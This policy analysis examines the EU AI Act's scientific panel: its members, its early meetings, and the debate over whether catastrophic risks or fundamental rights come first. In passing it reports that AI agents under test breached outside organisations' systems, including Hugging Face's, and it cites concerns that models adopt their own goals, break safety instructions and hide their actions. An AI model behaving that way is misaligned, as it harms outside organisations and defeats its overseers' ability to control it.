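The list published by the European Commission has 49 EU and EEA nationals and 11 people from other countries, one fewer than the 12 allowed. Belgium, France, Germany, Italy, Poland, Spain and Sweden each have three members, the maximum, so a fourth German or French candidate could not get a seat, however good. Sixteen other EU and EEA countries have one member each. Of the 11 from elsewhere, Canada, the United Kingdom and the United States have two each, and Australia, China, Egypt, Switzerland and Ukraine have one each.

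The rules restrict members' nationality but not where they work, so the Commission could recruit from British and American research groups without using up the places open to non-EU nationals. Alessandro Abate, one of the three Italians, is at Oxford. Mantas Mazeika, who holds one of Lithuania's two seats, works for the Center for AI Safety (CAIS), an American non-profit. Conversely, Sahar Abdelnabi and Maksym Andriushchenko work in Tübingen, Germany, but count as non-EU members because they are Egyptian and Ukrainian, according to ELLIS (2026), a European network of machine-learning researchers.

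### The 60 members

The Commission gives no count of members by field. It says most work in academia and the rest in organisations linked to the public sector, independent research or civil society. The table lists 18 members once each, under the field in which they have done most of their work. It shows the range of fields but not how many members of the whole panel belong to each.

| Main field | Examples |
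|---|---|
| Machine learning | Yoshua Bengio, Mario Fritz, Maarten de Rijke |
| Safety research and evaluation | Marius Hobbhahn, Mantas Mazeika, Hjalmar Wijk |
| Biosecurity | Cassidy Nelson, Jassi Pannu |
| Cybersecurity | Vincent Lenders, Haralambos Mouratidis |
| Law | Céline Castets-Renard, Michèle Finck |
| Ethics | Judith Simon |
| Social science | Jakub Growiec (economics), Walter Quattrociocchi (online misinformation) |
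| Policy | Markus Anderljung, Nicolas Moës, Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh |

Technical specialists probably far outnumber lawyers, ethicists and social scientists on the panel. The European Commission calls the members "leading technical experts" and lists their expertise under the eight areas in the call, without mentioning fundamental rights. Its announcement of the appointments was a little broader, adding experience in industry and "societal impact" to frontier AI, engineering and technical auditing.

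No narrow specialism is likely to have the 31 votes an alert needs. ELLIS counts ten of its researchers among the panel's members, and even if all ten agreed on an alert, they would need 21 more votes. An alert therefore has to make sense to members outside the field it comes from. Biosecurity specialists would have to persuade people who have never worked with a pathogen, and lawyers would have to persuade computer scientists.

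Small groups can still do a lot of the preparation. Two lawyers and a machine-learning researcher could study discrimination across products without waiting for half the panel to take an interest, and so could a small team working on biological weapons. A field with no specialists would be much worse off, because its supporters might have the votes for an alert but nobody able to write a convincing one.

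The members nominated Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, an Irish researcher at the University of Cambridge, as chair. He used to run Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, which studies threats that could cause human extinction or the collapse of civilisation, and now works at the university's Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence. Two other members, José Hernández-Orallo and Lorenzo Pacchiardi, are also at the Leverhulme Centre, and Charlotte Stix and Anna Katariina Wisakanto used to be, according to Cambridge's Institute for Technology and Humanity. The chair has a say in who gets each task and whether a hearing goes ahead, so his interests could influence the panel beyond his one vote.

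The vice-chair, Nicolas Moës of Belgium, has led The Future Society, an AI governance non-profit that signed the civil-society letter objecting to making rights risks optional in the Code. Two panel members, Bengio and the Medical University of Vienna researcher Matthias Samwald, took the other side. They helped lead the drafting of the Code's safety chapter and supported the narrow reading of systemic risk.

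These positions are a better guide to how the members might vote than their fields are. Samwald works at a medical university and Bengio is a machine-learning researcher, but both supported the narrow reading of the definition. Either might still vote for an alert about discrimination if the evidence linked the harm to advanced capabilities.

Counting computer scientists as votes for catastrophic risks and lawyers as votes for fundamental rights would also misclassify some people, because a person's field doesn't always show which harms they study. According to CAIS, Mazeika has worked on machine ethics as well as catastrophic risks and a test of dangerous knowledge in AI models. Growiec is an economist who has written about the risk of human extinction from AI. A machine-learning researcher might measure bias, and a lawyer might work on liability for cyberattacks.

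A specialist in one risk may also think the panel should start with another. The Centre for Long-Term Resilience's *CLTR appoints Dr Cassidy Nelson as Head of Biosecurity Policy* describes Nelson's work on biological threats and her earlier career as a public-health doctor in Australia. She is an obvious person to ask about pathogens, but she could conclude that other bodies already cover biosecurity well and that the panel would add more elsewhere. Similarly, a rights lawyer could decide that courts and data-protection authorities are better placed to deal with discrimination.

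The appointments seem to have caused little public controversy, and no rights group or company appears to have published an objection to them between June and early December 2026. That is weak evidence that rights groups and companies are satisfied, since the panel has had only six months to show how its members will vote.

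## The arguments for each priority, and what the panel has done

Most of the panel's known work in those six months has concerned loss of control, after a series of incidents in which AI models under test broke into the systems of real organisations. On 9 October 2026 the members held a special meeting with Henna Virkkunen, the European Commission vice-president responsible for technology. The Commission lists three subjects for the meeting: the incidents, "monitorability" (how well people can follow what a model is doing) and recursive self-improvement, in which AI helps to build better AI.

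The panel then contributed questions to the AI Office's requests for information from OpenAI and Anthropic. According to the European Commission, the office asked the companies about every case in which a model had breached containment, whether the EU was affected, and what they had changed as a result. *KI-Angriffe* (2026), a report by the German news agency dpa-AFX, shows that the Commission had already approached both companies by the day of the special meeting, so the panel's questions probably went into a follow-up. According to Uuk's *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (2026), the Commission also asked about reports that new models are becoming harder to monitor. Panel members had discussed that problem in October and may have suggested the question.

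The meeting of 23 November was the panel's second regular one and its first in person, so the first regular meeting must have taken place online, some time after the appointments in June. In the afternoon, members discussed the scope of their initial work in five areas:

- evaluations
- cyber risk
- harmful manipulation and socio-technical risks
- CBRN risks
- loss of control

The list closely follows the four mandatory risks in the Code of Practice, with evaluations and socio-technical risks added. Discrimination would fit under socio-technical risks, but the Commission does not name it in its account. Three of the five areas are catastrophic risks. The members were still working out what to do in each area, so the list is weak evidence of how they will spend their time.

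The Commission's accounts of the October and November meetings mention no alert, opinion or recommendation. The panel has probably not issued a major opinion or recommendation, because the Commission must publish them unless doing so would reveal trade secrets, confidential business information or the EU's strategic interests. It is less clear whether the panel has issued an alert, since alerts can stay confidential.

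### The incidents and the EU's response

Soares (2026) writes in *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough* that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google all reported that year that models had reached outside organisations' systems during tests. The Commission also acknowledged that OpenAI had failed to submit a report required by the Act about an earlier incident in May. The panel had good reason to ask about *every* breach, since regulators cannot assume they have heard of them all.

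The Commission first used its new powers before the special meeting, when it asked leading developers about cybersecurity, safety and copyright, according to Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*. The AI Office later asked OpenAI and Anthropic about the incidents because it found the documents they had volunteered insufficient, according to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), a summary of a Euronews report.

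It is unclear how far the Act reaches in these cases. Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) raised the question of whether it covers models that escape from testing. The Commission told Soares that providers of the most advanced models have duties from the start of a model's large pre-training run until its retirement. Gianmarco Gori, a legal researcher at the Vrije Universiteit Brussel, replied that there is no clear consensus, because the Act is product legislation built around placing things on the market.

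The same doubt applies to the panel's alerts, which have to concern a general-purpose AI model. The Act's definition of such models excludes those used for research before their release. The panel's power to issue an alert would be clearer if the model was already on sale, or if tests showed that a released model shared the weakness. Otherwise, the panel might have no power to issue an alert about the models that provide some of the best evidence for working on loss of control.

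Harshvardhan Pandit of Trinity College Dublin's AI Accountability Lab told Soares that a provider could simply say it had shut the model down and moved to another. He suggested that regulators clarify which safeguards they could require, such as limits on internet access until a company has fixed the problem. The panel could advise on that without issuing an alert.

### The case for catastrophic risks first

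Most public arguments about priorities concern enforcement or the Code, and few mention the panel's agenda. One example is an open letter to the European Council, the body of EU heads of state and government. The Future Society and two other non-profits, CeSIA and Pour Demain, wrote it with two members of the European Parliament and researchers including Stuart Russell. As Uuk summarises it, they argue that systemic risk changed sharply in 2026, as the latest models acquired dangerous cyberattack capabilities and capable systems attacked European IT systems. They want the Commission to follow its requests for information with evaluations and, if necessary, fines and removal from the market. They also want the EU to be able to check providers' claims about computing power and test results, which the panel could help with.

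The letter does not ask the panel to rank catastrophic risks above rights. One argument for doing so is the size of the harm. A pandemic started with a model's help could kill people in many countries, and no regulator could undo it. *UN Security Council hears AI lab chiefs on loss-of-control risk* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Yoshua Bengio, a member of the EU panel, told the Council in September that AI companies themselves admit catastrophic risks, and called for a licensing system for the most advanced AI.

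The Act defines risk as a combination of the size of a harm and its probability, so the panel has to weigh one against the other. For illustration, a risk with a one in 1,000 chance each year of killing a million people would cause an average of 1,000 deaths a year, even though nobody would die in most years. If the true chance were one in 100,000, the average would be ten. Nobody can estimate the probability of an AI-assisted pandemic precisely enough to choose between figures like these, so this kind of calculation won't settle the panel's priorities.

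Irreversibility is a better argument, because it holds even when the probability is unknown. Regulators usually learn from accidents, but after a large enough catastrophe they may not get the chance. The Ethics Advice Mechanism's *The next phase of artificial intelligence*, a joint statement of 16 November 2026 by the European Group on Ethics and the Commission's chief scientific advisors, gives this argument some support by recommending stronger testing, human oversight and safeguards for deployments that are high-risk, highly autonomous or difficult to reverse. Harm to rights can also be irreversible for the victim, as when a faked sexual image spreads online, but society can still correct the system that caused it.

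Scarce expertise is another reason to put catastrophic risks first. India Today's *EU unveils global AI watchdog team as landmark AI Act takes effect* (2026) reported in July that the AI Office was adding 38 staff to monitor AI companies, though it is unclear whether they overlap with the 36 whom Stan counted in its evaluation unit. Uuk's *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112* (2026) cites the New York Times as still putting the AI safety unit at only about 40 people in late September. Brando Benifei, one of the Parliament's lead negotiators on the Act, wants the office to have more resources and technical expertise. Axel Voss, a German conservative in the Parliament, has said enforcement is "not on the level" he would like.

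This shows that the office needs help, but not that it needs help most with catastrophic risks. Few people can judge whether a model gives meaningful help with a pathogen, and some of them sit on the panel. But a unit of 40 is also unlikely to have many people who can trace one model's bias through hiring, lending and welfare systems. If the office mainly recruits safety specialists, the panel might add more by supplying the skills the office lacks.

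The incidents make the danger look less speculative. The UN's 40-member Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, a separate body that Bengio also co-chairs, studied the breach of Hugging Face's systems by OpenAI's agents (AI systems that act on their own over many steps). Bengio said in the panel's *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026) that the incident had combined three conditions for loss of control: a misaligned goal, the ability to pursue it and surroundings that allowed it.

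The UN panel's immediate conclusion was that basic cybersecurity practices had been overlooked and that safeguards were not keeping up with capabilities. Its graver concern was that current training methods can lead agents to adopt their own goals, knowingly break safety instructions and hide what they do. It did not predict severe loss of control, but it also did not treat the uncertainty as a sign that AI will stay controllable. The incidents are therefore good evidence that containment can fail and that outsiders can be harmed, but much weaker evidence that mass harm is close. We can learn almost nothing about bioweapons from them, so they cannot justify putting every catastrophic risk first.

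### Whether other bodies already protect rights

The argument for catastrophic risks would be much stronger if the panel could safely leave discrimination and privacy to others. Courts, equality bodies and data-protection authorities already deal with these harms. The July 2026 amendments to the Act also ban AI systems that generate child sexual abuse material or sexual images of people without their consent, with effect from 2 December 2026.

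The Digital Services Act also covers more than it did when CDT Europe criticised its gaps in 2025, because the Commission has since designated ChatGPT as a very large online search engine. Lena-Maria Böswald of the think tank interface, whose analysis Uuk summarises, sees that law as the main framework for risks from ChatGPT's design and use, including risks to fundamental rights, elections and minors. She thinks the AI Act is still needed because the Digital Services Act does not regulate how companies build or train models. She recommends that the teams enforcing the two laws connect their risk assessments.

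The AI Act's own protections for people affected by high-risk systems take effect later. Article 27 requires some organisations to assess how a high-risk system will affect fundamental rights before they start using it. This could cover a public body that uses AI to decide who gets a benefit. According to Uuk, the duty applies only from 2 December 2027. The Commission is still consulting on the template for the assessment, and comments are due by 15 January 2027.

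The panel's first term ends around June 2028, so the duty will be in force for only the term's last six months. The Act's wider rules for certain high-risk systems also start in December 2027, and those for systems built into regulated products start in August 2028, according to Xinhua's *EU to expand enforcement of AI Act from August 2* (2026).

Even then, each assessment will cover only one organisation's use of a system. A bank might find its lending tool acceptable without learning that the same underlying model produces a similar bias in many other products. Users must send their results to the national authorities, which could look for such patterns and ask the panel to help, but the authorities may not be ready. *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* (Gao, 2026) reports that by March 2026, seven months after the deadline, only eight member states had told the Commission which authority would be their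 single point of contact. More may have done so since, and the delay does not stop existing equality bodies from working.

Other bodies therefore protect rights to some extent, but mostly product by product, and an important part of the system is a year away. There is also work on loss of control elsewhere. The UN panel studies it, and 22 countries, led by Finland and Norway, have called for an international body to monitor AI safety. If other bodies' work is a reason for the EU panel to do less on discrimination, it is also a reason to do less on loss of control, unless the EU panel can show it would add something the others can't.

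### The case for fundamental rights first

Lazaro Cabrera and colleagues argued in March 2025, before the panel had any members, that harms to rights "are already happening today". Their examples include discrimination, models that reproduce personal data or make false claims about real people, and apps that create fake nude images of children and adults. They were criticising the third draft of the Code. They asked for assessment of these risks to be mandatory alongside the others, but did not ask for rights to come first.

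The panel can measure any existing harms to fundamental rights sooner than it can measure the chance of a catastrophe. To test for discrimination, researchers can give a model the same job application many times and change only the applicant's name. If applications with women's names consistently score lower, the model is responding to the name. Researchers can repeat the test on an older model to see whether the bias grows with capability, and with different companies' instructions to see whether it persists through normal changes to the product. They can also run it again after the provider tries to fix the problem.

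Lazaro Cabrera and her co-authors offer less precise evidence than this. They refer to a broad scientific consensus that models discriminate, and to emerging research suggesting that advanced models do so covertly, but they give no error rates, sample sizes or estimates of how many people are affected. CDT Europe's example of prejudice against African-American English is more specific, but it concerns how models respond to a dialect and does not show how many people lose a job or a loan. To make a strong case for putting discrimination first, supporters would need figures from current models and the products people use.

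The more distinctive argument is about reach. A biased human recruiter affects one employer's applicants, while a flaw in a popular model can affect every product built on it. The companies that build those products usually cannot inspect or change the training data. Lazaro Cabrera and her co-authors give the example of LAION-5B, a large public set of images. Outside researchers could find child sexual abuse material in it only because the dataset was open. Most training data is closed, so often only the model's provider can find and remove such material.

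One objection is that the harm still depends on how the model is used. A model's gender bias may do little damage when the model suggests recipes and a lot when it ranks job applicants. A regulator that knows the labour market can hear from rejected applicants and order the employer to stop, and the panel can do neither. The Code's drafters hold a similar position.

Both levels matter in policing, for example. According to Uuk, Martina Prpic of the European Parliamentary Research Service found that bias in training data remains one of the biggest challenges for police use of AI, and concluded that human oversight is indispensable. Where the police use a general-purpose model, its provider could reduce bias before release, but the police would still have to check how their officers use the results. The objection is a strong reason not to send the panel every complaint about a biased product.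 It is weaker when tests find the same bias in many products, because no single product's regulator is well placed to see the whole pattern.

Supporters can also cite the Act, which includes fundamental rights in its definition of systemic risk. When enforcement began, the Commission listed threats to fundamental rights as a systemic risk alongside CBRN incidents, loss of control, cyber offence and harmful manipulation, India Today reported. This makes it harder to argue that such threats are outside the panel's work. But a press statement cannot settle whether the definition should be read narrowly or broadly, and neither reading puts rights ahead of other harms.

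### How far the panel can do both

Some organisations treat the choice as partly false. The Future Society signed both the 2025 letter defending rights risks in the Code and the open letter about loss of control and cyberattacks. It also joined AI Safety Connect's *Statement on RSI 2026* (2026), which calls for limits on recursive self-improvement and lists large-scale manipulation and systematic human rights violations among the crises that governments must prevent. The joint statement by the ethics group and the scientific advisors treats safety and security as "absolute prerequisites" and calls for regulation that always safeguards fundamental rights. These documents show that concern about one kind of harm often goes with concern about the other, but they don't settle which the panel's 60 members should address first.

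The two priorities overlap most clearly on manipulation. A test of whether a model can secretly change voters' opinions is useful both to members worried about mass influence operations and to members worried about freedom of thought. If researchers also compare the effects on different groups, they might find that the model is especially good at manipulating children or people who speak a minority language.

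Evaluation methods overlap less. Whether researchers are studying bias or cyberattacks, they need access to the model, enough trials to separate a real effect from chance, and a way to repeat the test after an update. They also need to know whether the model behaves differently when it detects that it is being tested. The specialised parts are harder to share. A study of whether a model helps novices with dangerous biology needs biologists and strict security, while a study of hiring needs people who understand recruitment and equality law.

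The panel can also divide its work. With each member on one team, it could form 20 teams of three, enough for several projects on each kind of risk. There will be far fewer in practice, because most members work in academia and the European Commission already expects them to attend meetings, do preparatory work and comment on documents, mostly without pay. Its call for applications did not say how many days this would take. The Advisory Forum could take on some of the work. On 18 November the panel's chair and a co-chair of the Forum discussed with the AI Board how their bodies could work together, according to the European Commission's *AI Board holds its tenth meeting* (2026). The Forum could, for example, gather accounts from people affected by AI decisions, and the panel could then test the models involved.

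Dividing the work among teams helps most in the early stages, and less once a team wants to issue an alert and needs 31 votes. The AI Office's small staff would also have to split its attention between two simultaneous alerts. The members can prepare work on bioweapons and discrimination at the same time, but may have to choose which to finish first.

Dividing the panel equally among areas can also favour one kind of risk. If the panel split its 60 members evenly across the five areas it discussed in November, 36 would work on CBRN, cyber risk and loss of control, and 12 on evaluations. The remaining 12 would cover discrimination, manipulation and every other socio-technical risk.
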